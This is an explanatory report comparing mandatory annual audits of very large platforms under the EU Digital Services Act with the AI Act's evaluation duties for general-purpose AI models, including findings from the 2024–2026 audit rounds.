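# Mandatory audits of large platforms and external evaluation of general-purpose AI models in EU law

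## What outside checks does EU law apply to large platforms and to AI models?

The European Union regulates the largest online services and the most capable AI models under two separate laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of October 2022 covers social networks, marketplaces, search engines and other online services that carry or point to other people's content. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems and the general-purpose models on which many of them run. Both laws require companies to identify and reduce the large-scale harms their products could cause, and the companies do most of this work themselves. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must also pay an outside organisation to audit them every year. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it does not require an outside audit, and developers can do the evaluations in-house.

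People disagree about whether the law should go further and require outside audits of frontier developers (the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability). In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required annual audits. Critics of the bill objected chiefly to the cost of compliance and the possible effect on innovation, according to the law firm Freshfields' *The rise of audits as a regulatory tool for tech* (2025). The platform audits offer some evidence, since auditors have worked through three annual rounds of them from 2024 to 2026, including at companies that also build frontier models, such as Google and Meta. It is still an open question whether that experience supports or weakens the case for mandatory audits of frontier models, and what it implies about who should pay for them and who could credibly carry them out.

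### The largest platforms under the DSA

The DSA's strictest duties apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, formally designates each service, and the strict duties start four months after it notifies the company. The Commission is also the main regulator of these services, but it shares supervision with national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators.

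"Systemic risk" in the DSA is a list. The Council of the European Union's text of the law names four groups of risk that a company must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

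The risks must stem from the design or functioning of the service or from the way people use it. A company must assess them at least once a year and before it launches any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to mitigate the risks it finds. The list does not set a threshold for how much illegal content or harm to minors is too much.

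### The most capable models under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. All providers of such models must produce some documents, including technical documentation and a copyright policy. The heavier duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of computer arithmetic), according to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission can also decide that a model belongs in this class.

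The AI Act defines "systemic risk" by general criteria, not a closed list. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official page of the Act's definitions, ties the term to risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, and can spread at scale to products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The examples are in the Act's preamble, where artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health or democratic processes.

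The two meanings overlap. Illegal content and effects on democracy appear in both laws, and a chatbot inside a designated platform can fall under the DSA while the model that powers it falls under the AI Act. But the DSA starts from a service that tens of millions of people already use, and much of any relevant harm is already under way when the auditor arrives. The AI Act starts from what a model can do, which may include things that nobody has yet done with it.

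The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to investigate the models' providers, order corrections and impose fines only since 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the providers.

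### Audits, evaluations and degrees of assurance

People use the word "audit" for quite different activities. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, apply it to any empirical study that compares an algorithmic system's performance with expected behaviour as part of a wider process of accountability. On that definition a journalist's test of a hiring algorithm is an audit, and so is most testing of AI models. The legal and accounting sense is narrower, and it is the more useful one for comparing the two laws:

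- An **audit** is a structured check by an outside body of whether a firm meets stated criteria, ending in a formal conclusion. Example: an accounting firm checks whether a platform published its transparency report on time, in full and with accurate figures, and concludes "positive".
- An **external evaluation** is testing of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards by a body independent of its provider. Example: an outside laboratory measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

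The evaluation in the example produces a measurement, and someone still has to decide whether the measured level is acceptable. Before an audit can take place, someone must already have set the criteria.

A second set of terms sorts checks by who performs them. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish three kinds by the checker's relationship to the developer:

- A **first-party** check is internal. Example: a platform's own staff review its recommendation algorithm.
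- A **second-party** check comes from a contractor. Example: the platform hires one of the "Big Four" accounting firms to do the review.
- A **third-party** check comes from a body with no contract with the developer. Example: a university group studies the algorithm with data it has obtained independently.

The DSA's mandatory audits are second-party checks by this standard, since the platform selects and hires its auditor. Freshfields calls the same auditors independent third parties. This looser usage is the common one in policy debate, where "third-party" usually means only that the checker is neither the company nor the regulator, regardless of who chose or paid it. Hartmann and colleagues use the stricter definition because they worry about "audit washing", in which a contractor caters to its client and the client gains a certificate of good conduct. The same worry applies to an AI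 evaluator paid by a developer, so the strict definition does not favour either law.

Outside checks also differ in how much confidence they give. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for DSA audits, defines **reasonable assurance** as a "high but not absolute" level based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. The yearly audit of a company's accounts gives this level of assurance. **Limited assurance** is lower. The accountant does less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. Accountants often review half-year accounts this way. The DSA requires reasonable assurance on every duty within the audit's scope, including those on systemic risk. This is a demanding standard for questions such as whether a platform has dealt adequately with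 threats to civic discourse.

### The two regimes side by side

The DSA column below is based on the Council of the European Union's text and the Commission's audit rules. The AI Act column is based on the Act and the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
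| Firms covered | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who does the check | An outside auditing organisation that the platform selects and hires | The provider or an outside evaluator; under the Code, outside evaluators by default |
| Frequency | At least once a year | No fixed interval; in particular before a model first goes on the market, with continuous risk assessment afterwards |
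| Yardstick | The DSA's due-diligence duties and any commitments under its codes of conduct; audit criteria start from the platform's own benchmarks | Protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art"; the Code, for its signatories |
| Who pays | The platform, which also pays an annual fee towards the Commission's supervision | The provider for its own evaluations; the EU budget for the AI Office |
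| Publication | Audit report, risk assessment, mitigation measures and the platform's response to the audit, within three months of receiving the audit report; the platform may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages | No general duty to publish evaluation results; Code signatories publish summaries where systemic risk makes it necessary |
| Regulator's own powers | Demand data and explanations of algorithms, investigate, fine | Demand information, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, order corrections, fine |

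The European Commission describes DSA audits as "one among several sources of information and analysis" for regulators. The Commission receives the full audit reports, including anything that platforms remove from the public versions. Vetted researchers can also obtain platform data to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues found no equivalent access in the AI Act. They consider this a serious gap because, in their view, independent researchers and civil society groups catch harms that compliance checks miss. Applying the platform audit model to AI would therefore require considering the other checks that supplement DSA audits.

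The AI Office may evaluate AI models directly in two cases, according to *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, RGPD's reprint of the provision: when the information it has obtained from a provider is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert from the AI Act's scientific panel.

### Mandatory and optional

The table roughly shows that audits are mandatory for platforms and evaluations are optional for models, but this summary is misleading about both.

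A mandatory audit can leave hard questions unanswered, because the DSA allows for cases in which an auditor cannot examine some element or reach an opinion, provided the auditor explains why in the report. Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion. An audit can also rely on a weak benchmark. If a platform's benchmark for protecting minors is that it offers parental controls, an auditor could confirm that the controls exist and work as described without learning much about whether children are safer. When an auditor finds the platform compliant with its own benchmark but has remarks on the benchmark itself, the European Commission's rules provide for a conclusion of "positive with comments". The same rules also call for deeper tests, such as comparing how the platform addressed a risk before and after it introduced a measure. How often auditors have done this has to be checked against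 the record of the three audit rounds.

Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them, but using outside evaluators is optional. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the provision that requires evaluation, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the AI Act's preamble, provides for testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

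The Code of Practice narrows that choice. Its first draft already called for independent expert testing before deployment, which went beyond the Act, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out. The final Code makes external evaluation the default, with exceptions. By Soares's account, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the relevant chapter, on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. So most leading Western developers need a ground for doing without external evaluation, while Meta has to show in another way that it meets the Act's duties.

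Voluntary commitments also have different consequences under the two laws. When a platform makes commitments under one of the DSA's codes of conduct, its auditor must check each year whether it has kept them. An AI developer that signs the Code of Practice faces no comparable annual audit. Outsiders may well test its model, but the AI Office is responsible for checking whether the company follows the Code.

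## How does a mandatory audit under the Digital Services Act work?

Article 37 of the DSA requires the yearly audit, and the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how the auditor must conduct it. The audited duties range from writing readable terms and conditions to assessing systemic risks.

The first audit period starts on the day the DSA's strictest duties begin to apply to the platform. Each later period must begin when the previous one ends, so that the audits cover the whole year.

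### Selection, independence and contract

The Council of the European Union's text of Article 37 sets three specific limits on the platform's choice of auditor:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so in the 12 months after it.
- The auditor must not have carried out the platform's DSA audits for more than 10 consecutive years.
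- The auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

According to the delegated regulation's preamble, the first limit covers advice on internal controls and even one-off tests of a content moderation system. But the firm that audits the company's annual accounts can also carry out its DSA audit.

Auditors must also have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics. Several organisations can share the work. Each must be independent, but they can meet the expertise requirement jointly, so an accounting firm could bring in computer scientists to test a recommendation algorithm.

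The platform has to verify all of this before it hires an auditor. The German think tank SNV complained in *Auditing platforms under the DSA* that the Commission's draft left it unclear how platforms should judge an auditor's independence. The final preamble suggests looking at evidence such as earlier contracts between the platform and the auditor, certifications and scientific publications.

The platform and the auditor then sign a contract that sets out every duty the auditor will check, the timetable, the procedure for requesting data and a way to settle disputes. The auditor must attach the contract to its report. The platform may not use the contract, or anything else, to influence the auditor's methods or conclusions.

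### Access and risk analysis

Before the auditor starts, the platform must hand over a description of its internal controls, the measures it uses to monitor and ensure its own compliance. One such control might be a weekly report on how many user complaints have gone unanswered for more than three days. The platform must also explain its decision-making structures and relevant algorithms. The auditor can then ask for any data it needs, including personal data, and the platform must give it access to IT systems, test environments, staff, premises and subcontractors.

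The auditor next estimates, for each duty, the risk that it will reach the wrong conclusion. The delegated regulation divides this "audit risk" into three parts:

- Inherent risk comes from the service and the duty themselves. A service used mainly by children has a higher inherent risk on the protection of minors than a hotel booking site.
- Control risk is the risk that the platform's own controls fail to prevent or correct an error in what it tells the auditor.
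- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses such an error.

Accounting textbooks often calculate overall audit risk by multiplying inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. If an auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%, it must reduce detection risk to 25% to keep the overall risk at 5% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05). The auditor therefore has to check more thoroughly when controls are weaker. The delegated regulation follows the same logic but does not prescribe a formula or a maximum risk.

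### Audit criteria and the platform's benchmarks

Many DSA duties use terms that need interpretation. Article 23, for example, requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" provide manifestly illegal content. Under Article 10 of the delegated regulation, the auditor must define audit criteria for each duty "on the basis of" information the platform has supplied about its controls, including the platform's own benchmarks. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point at which errors or deviations become large enough to affect its conclusions.

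*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Facebook's benchmark for "frequently" starts at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. An auditor that adopts this benchmark may not ask whether seven is too high a threshold.

Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the law themselves, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA, and that they may use the platform's metrics only if these are compatible with it. This seems the better reading of Article 37, since a delegated regulation supplements the DSA and cannot weaken it. But auditors can argue for deferring to the platform, because the delegated regulation's preamble, in discussing "positive with comments" opinions, refers to compliance "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider". In its contract with Meta for the first Facebook audit, the accounting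 firm EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation.

### Evidence, tests and "reasonable doubts"

The auditor's evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable. If the auditor uses a sample, it must choose a representative one without interference from the platform and justify the sample's size in the report. For a personalised service, the auditor may need to sample different groups of users separately.

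The delegated regulation requires different amounts of work depending on the object of the check:

| Object of the check | Method | When it is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's internal controls | Tests and analysis | For every duty |
| Compliance with the duty itself | Analysis of information such as documents, logs and code | For every duty |
| Compliance with the duty itself | Tests, such as measurements and experiments | Where the auditor has "reasonable doubts" or considers tests necessary |

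The last two rows matter most for algorithms. According to Holznagel, EY's first audit of YouTube included an analysis of information in which EY inspected the recommender system's documentation and code and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. An experiment would involve setting up accounts that pose as 14-year-olds and recording the videos that YouTube recommends to them. The auditor has to run such experiments only if it has reasonable doubts or decides that it needs them.

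The delegated regulation lists three sources of reasonable doubt: the auditor's professional scepticism, outside indications such as Commission guidance or reports by the European Board for Digital Services, and events during the audit, such as a crisis. The list is not exhaustive, and Holznagel thinks the opening of a Commission investigation should count too. He also asks how an auditor could have no doubts about recommender systems, given what researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have reported about them.

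The preamble is stricter than the rule. It states that methods for auditing algorithmic systems "should include tests", and mentions adversarial testing and data scraping. A preamble can guide how a rule is interpreted but does not create a duty, so the auditor largely decides whether to test. This is somewhat circular, because an auditor that has only read the platform's documents is less likely to find a reason for doubt than one that has experimented with the system.

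### Special methods for systemic risks

Articles 13 and 14 of the delegated regulation add questions that the auditor must answer about the duties to assess systemic risks (Article 34 of the DSA) and to mitigate them (Article 35).

On risk assessment, the questions include:

- How did the platform identify its risks, including those specific to a country or language, and did it identify them appropriately?
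- How did it estimate each risk's probability and severity, and was the estimate appropriate?
- Did it test its assumptions with the groups most affected?
- Did it correctly identify new features that were likely to have a critical impact, and assess them before launch?

The auditor must examine whether the platform's mitigation measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. It must also examine the platform's reasons for not using a measure listed in Article 35, such as changing its recommender system. The auditor must test the platform's internal controls and evaluate how the compliance officers did their jobs and how senior management took part in decisions about risk. Again, it must directly test the risk assessment or the mitigation measures only where there is reasonable doubt or where it considers such tests necessary.

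Holznagel finds these provisions ambiguous. Most of the detail concerns how the platform carried out its assessment, which could support the view that auditors only need to review the process. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors in the first round mostly limited themselves to procedural checks. The text does not easily support that approach, because it pairs several "how" questions with a "whether" question about the result. An auditor cannot judge whether a platform identified its risks "appropriately" without some view of what the risks are. But the provisions do not fill the gap left by the DSA's list of risks, because they set no threshold for how effective a measure has to be.

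### From conclusions to an overall opinion

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, and the conclusions together determine its overall opinion. Both use the same scale:

| | Conclusion on one duty | Overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | Every conclusion is "positive" |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not change the conclusion | At least one conclusion is "positive with comments" and none is "negative" |
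| Negative | The platform did not comply | At least one conclusion is "negative" |

A single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that meets 59 duties and fails one gets the same opinion as a platform that fails all 60. In the first round, all but one of the 19 audit reports contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The overall opinion therefore carries little information, and readers need the individual conclusions to tell the platforms apart. The auditor gives a separate opinion on commitments under each code of conduct, so breaching a voluntary commitment does not make the opinion on the legal duties negative.

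Some audit reports use finer categories. The 2025 report on Google's app store (Google, 2025) distinguishes "not in compliance" from "partial compliance", which it labels "negative – except for". It also marks partial failures that the company has since remedied. This fits the delegated regulation, which requires the auditor to document a failure that lasted for only part of the audit period.

The scale works less well for disclaimers of opinion. A report with one disclaimer and otherwise "positive" conclusions fits none of the three definitions of an overall opinion. But a report with ten disclaimers, one "positive with comments" conclusion and no "negative" conclusions fits the wording of "positive with comments", even though the auditor reached no conclusion on ten duties.

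### Recommendations, response and publication

If the overall opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the breach. Albert reports that X, for instance, refused to implement its first auditor's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's ongoing investigation. A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine, because the Commission bases its enforcement decisions on its own findings.

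The platform must send the reports to the Commission and the national Digital Services Coordinator without undue delay, and has three months to publish them. The public version may leave out confidential or security-sensitive passages and information that could harm users, but the platform must give the authorities its reasons for the removals. The public does not get these reasons, so an outside reader cannot easily judge whether a removal was justified.

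### One duty from start to finish

EY's first audit of Facebook shows how the steps fit together for one narrow duty. Article 16(4) of the DSA requires a platform to confirm receipt without undue delay when someone notifies it of illegal content. Holznagel quotes from the audit report.

1. **Scope.** The contract lists the duties to audit. EY reached no conclusion on three neighbouring provisions, Articles 16(1), 16(5) and 16(6), because of ongoing Commission investigations. Article 16(4) was not among the provisions it left out.
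2. **Risk analysis.** Facebook sends its confirmations automatically. The main risk is that the software fails for some users or some types of notice.
3. **Criteria.** EY generally used the wording of the DSA as its criterion and added Meta's own definition where one existed. "Undue delay" is the phrase that needs defining here. For users' complaints, a different duty, Facebook's benchmark is 72 hours.
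4. **Test.** EY inspected a submission made through Facebook's notice mechanism and ascertained that a confirmation went out "automatically and without undue delay".
5. **Conclusion.** An immediate confirmation satisfies any plausible definition of "undue delay", so evidence of this kind supports a "positive" conclusion. Had the confirmations failed for two months for everyone using the phone app, the auditor could have reached a "negative" one.
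6. **Follow-up.** A negative conclusion on Article 16(4) alone would have made the overall opinion negative. EY would have had to recommend a repair with a deadline, and Meta would have had a month to respond in its implementation report.

Even for such a simple duty, the strength of the conclusion depends on the test. Holznagel notes that EY does not say in its test descriptions whether it tried different interfaces, inputs or dummy accounts. A more demanding auditor could send many notices and measure the responses, as Holznagel points out testers did under Germany's earlier Network Enforcement Act. The delegated regulation permits such a test but would not have required it unless EY had reasonable doubts.

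### No licence, no inspections and no detailed standard

Auditors of company accounts need a licence, and public bodies inspect their work and can punish them. In 2025, Britain's regulator fined the accounting firm BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence, a case that Albert stresses was unrelated to the DSA. Neither Article 37 nor the delegated regulation sets up a comparable system for DSA auditors. The platform checks their qualifications, and no public body is responsible for approving the auditors or inspecting their files.

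The nearest substitute is a rule that each audit must also cover whether the platform complied with the audit rules in the previous year. The same firm may do both audits, but it is then partly reviewing an audit it took part in, and must explain in its report how it kept the assessment objective.

Auditors also have no detailed standard to follow. The delegated regulation lists questions and minimum procedures, but it does not specify, for example, how many notices an auditor should send to test Article 16(4). Its report template includes the auditing standards applied, but only "as applicable". DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a comparison of eight audit reports on the rules for influencer advertising, found striking inconsistencies in what the auditors measured and how they defined compliance. The industry has written its own guidance on at least one question. The European Contact Group,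 a group of large accounting firms, advises auditors that in many cases they should withhold conclusions on duties that the Commission is investigating.

The DSA requires the Commission to support voluntary standards for these audits, and any new delegated rules would have to take them into account. In December 2025, Albert wrote that the Commission had yet to clarify what it expects from audits of systemic risk duties. In August 2026, the Commission's current consolidated version of the delegated regulation was still the original text of 2 February 2024.

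## What have three rounds of platform audits shown?

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024 and the second in late 2025. The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, so there are individual results but no totals yet.

### The three rounds in numbers

The first round covered 19 services. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* puts the reports' total length at almost 3,000 pages. It divides the DSA into 178 provisions, of which 109 on average were out of scope for a given service, leaving about 70 per audit.

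Albert reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits. EY did ten, including those of Facebook, Instagram and five Google services, while Deloitte did four and KPMG three. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialised firm, audited Wikipedia.

By the second round, 25 services needed an audit. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers all but the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, which had not published a report by December 2025. Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

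| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 19 | 23 | Incomplete on 1 December |
| Overall opinions | 18 negative, 1 not negative | 19 negative, 1 positive with comments, 1 positive, 2 without an opinion | No full count |
| Conclusions on single duties | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative | No full count |

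The figure of 18 negative opinions comes from KPMG's article on the first round. KPMG's later study gives a share of 84%, which would be 16 of 19. Eighteen is more plausible, because KPMG also reports that Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

The percentages in the last row appear to leave out disclaimers of opinion. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, lists the first-round conclusions for each platform, and the list adds up to 1,305 applicable duties:

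- 1,063 in compliance;
- 93 partly compliant;
- 39 not compliant;
- 110 without a conclusion.

Auditors found a full or partial failure on 10% of duties and reached no conclusion on 8%. Failures make up 11% of the duties on which they did reach a conclusion, the same as KPMG's share of negative conclusions.

The second round looks better on average, but results for some duties got worse. According to KPMG, negative conclusions on manipulative interface design fell from about 26% to 5%, and those on recommender systems fell to zero. But negative conclusions on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to tell people what it decided about the content they reported, rose from 15% to 43%. Those on the duty to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers" (organisations with a recognised role in reporting illegal content) rose from zero to 23%.

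It is hard to tell how much of the average improvement reflects better compliance, because four services were new to the audits in 2025 and auditors may have changed their approach. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from full compliance on all 77 applicable duties to the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. Part of this change may come from how the results were counted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave its second-round opinions on whole articles of the DSA and KPMG applied each opinion to every duty in the article.

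### Negative overall opinions, mostly positive conclusions on risk

Almost every service received a negative overall opinion in 2024, but auditors mostly gave favourable conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Albert reviewed all 19 reports and found that only X received a negative conclusion on either article. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers, and most of the remaining conclusions were "positive" or "positive with comments".

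These results are compatible because the overall opinion depends on the worst conclusion, which usually concerned something else. KPMG's 18 negative opinions also combine qualified and adverse opinions, which accountants distinguish. A **qualified** opinion means the company complied except for specific failures, while an **adverse** opinion means the failures are serious enough to undermine its compliance as a whole.

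The audits of Facebook and Instagram show that minor failings can be enough for a qualified opinion. Meta (2024) reported five "except for" findings across the two services, none of which was that Meta had misjudged a systemic risk. Meta had already fixed two of the problems. Its public library of advertisements had not explained why certain ads were taken down, and Facebook Dating had not let users turn off recommendations based on their activity on Meta's apps. The other three findings concerned information missing from transparency reports, such as a breakdown of moderation measures by type of violation.

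The favourable conclusions on systemic risk mostly concerned procedure. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned those criteria or formed its own view of the risks. Auditors of at least three services, including Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but did not name any feature that should have had one.

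The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* gives an example of what this approach can miss. TikTok's first risk assessment cited a tool that lets minors and parents set daily screen time limits. Neither the assessment nor the audit examined whether the tool worked. Documents from US litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to do little against harmful or problematic use by minors.

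FTI's first audit of X was more critical. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data influenced systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it. Under X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, borderline posts stay online but reach fewer people. FTI objected that X had counted this policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts online may also create risk.

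In the second round, auditors still commented often on Article 34(1), the basic duty to assess systemic risks. KPMG counts 32% "positive" conclusions, 45% "positive with comments", 5% "negative" and 18% without a conclusion. In their comments, auditors mostly asked for more formal documentation, particularly about new products.

### Borrowed criteria and little hands-on testing

EY's audit of Facebook relied on the wording of the DSA and Meta's own definitions, and the contract ruled out legal interpretation. The assurance report made Meta responsible for interpreting the requirements and defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no point in the audit where EY interpreted a duty itself or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

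Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Civil society groups had complained that this option was "non-sticky" on Facebook and Instagram, meaning that the user's choice did not last. EY, the auditor, did not raise this as a problem. It could detect a missing feature, as it did when it noticed that Facebook Dating had no such option, but it had no criterion for whether an existing feature gave people an effective choice.

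Other auditors sometimes set more concrete criteria. To check whether X's terms and conditions were in clear language, as Article 14 requires, FTI applied specific readability tests and disclosed the benchmark it used.

Zornetta found that auditors relied mainly on "substantive testing", while Holznagel found little testing, but the two studies use "testing" in different senses. Substantive testing is an accounting term for checking individual cases or results, such as a sample of moderation decisions, instead of relying on the company's controls. An auditor can do this entirely with records from the platform. Holznagel was looking for experiments on the live service and found no sign of broad testing of this kind. Zornetta also saw limited evidence of independent verification beyond what the platforms provided.

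The gap is most obvious for algorithms. EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion, conclusion or assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other audits, KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. Holznagel considers these risks a reason to investigate the algorithms further.

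EY may only have meant that it was not guaranteeing the systems as a whole. It did examine parts of the algorithms, as far as it thought necessary to judge compliance. Even so, a "positive" conclusion on YouTube's risk assessment does not mean that its recommender system is safe.

### Different tests for the same duty

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, looked more closely at how auditors handled algorithms. They chose four first-round reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. Two of the researchers read each report in full. The team then compared the auditors' methods, evidence and conclusions for three sets of duties:

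- **Control over recommendations.** EY reported that it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings, and that the settings had an effect. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG could not determine whether TikTok's settings had worked properly throughout the audit period.
- **Advertising to minors.** Platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY stated that it had validated how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but published no accuracy figures. For Meta's services, "reasonable certainty" meant the age that users had given themselves.
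- **Advertising based on sensitive data.** The law forbids ads based on profiling with data such as health or sexual orientation. EY checked that YouTube offered advertisers only permitted targeting options. For Meta, it noted that responsibility for the data in an advertiser's campaign lay elsewhere under a contract. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked ads that used forbidden keywords.

Solarova and colleagues conclude that different results may reflect different methods rather than different levels of compliance. For example, none of the three checks on sensitive data would reveal whether a platform reaches the same people indirectly, through patterns in their behaviour.

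The study covers only four reports, three of them from one auditor. It relies on the public versions, so the auditors may have done more than the researchers could see. Solarova and colleagues also suggest that auditors who admit the limits of their methods give worse marks than those who make unsupported claims. Their only example is TikTok, so it is better to treat this as a hypothesis.

Researchers propose testing with simulated users. An auditor could create two groups of accounts with the same interests, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, and have them use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor would then compare how many personalised ads each group saw. The researchers acknowledge that such tests are technically demanding, simplify real behaviour and can be hard to replicate.

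Zornetta's broader study covers all 19 first-round reports, also in their public versions, and focuses on transparency duties. Only 12 of the 19 services fully complied with Article 15(1), the basic duty to report on content moderation. Few auditors systematically compared the platforms' content moderation reports with their entries in the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, a check that could have revealed inconsistencies.

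Zornetta also found that differing audit periods made it virtually impossible to compare platforms. FTI's audit of X covered a full year, from 24 August 2023 to 23 August 2024 (X, 2024), while EY's audit of YouTube covered about nine months, from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024 (Google, *Independent Audit on YouTube*, 2024, title page).

### No conclusion while the Commission investigates

Insufficient evidence was one of the two main reasons auditors gave for the 110 missing conclusions in Zornetta's table. It accounted for 57 cases, including 30 at Booking.com and 18 at Zalando. Such disclaimers mean that a platform cannot demonstrate its compliance. At LinkedIn, auditors could not verify the transparency report because the company had no documented inventory of the processes and systems behind it.

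In the other 53 cases, the Commission was investigating the platform: 19 at AliExpress, 14 each at Facebook and Instagram, and 6 at TikTok. These disclaimers concerned some of the DSA's most important duties, including, at Facebook and TikTok, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, protecting minors, and giving researchers access to public data.

The European Contact Group, the accounting firms' association, defends this practice by arguing that the Commission may hold relevant evidence that the auditor has not seen. If that evidence is important enough, the auditor cannot be sure of its conclusion. Albert thinks audit firms also want to avoid the professional or legal challenges they could face if the Commission later contradicted their conclusions.

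Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and contains no explicit exception for duties under investigation. He considers three possible defences and rejects them all:

- **Confidentiality.** The platform may remove sensitive passages from the public report, but this does not allow the auditor to skip the work.
- **Lack of cooperation.** EY stated that Meta had cooperated fully and had not limited its procedures.
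- **Self-incrimination.** A company's right not to incriminate itself is limited and protects it at most against punishment, not against preventive measures. The auditors did not invoke this right anyway.

Auditors have a better argument than these three, since the DSA allows them to withhold an opinion if they explain why. The dispute is therefore about whether an auditor's own evidence is insufficient when the Commission holds evidence the auditor has not seen. Unseen evidence cannot be a sufficient reason in general, because former employees, researchers or national authorities may always hold some, and auditors still give conclusions on other duties. FTI also showed that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation. It assessed X's duties on systemic risks even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over those risks.

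The practice continued in the second round, when X's new auditor, BDO, gave no conclusions on duties under investigation. According to KPMG, BDO's conclusions on individual duties were all "positive" or "positive with comments", but BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of ongoing investigations. EY issued no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram for the same reason. Readers cannot tell from either result whether the platform complied.

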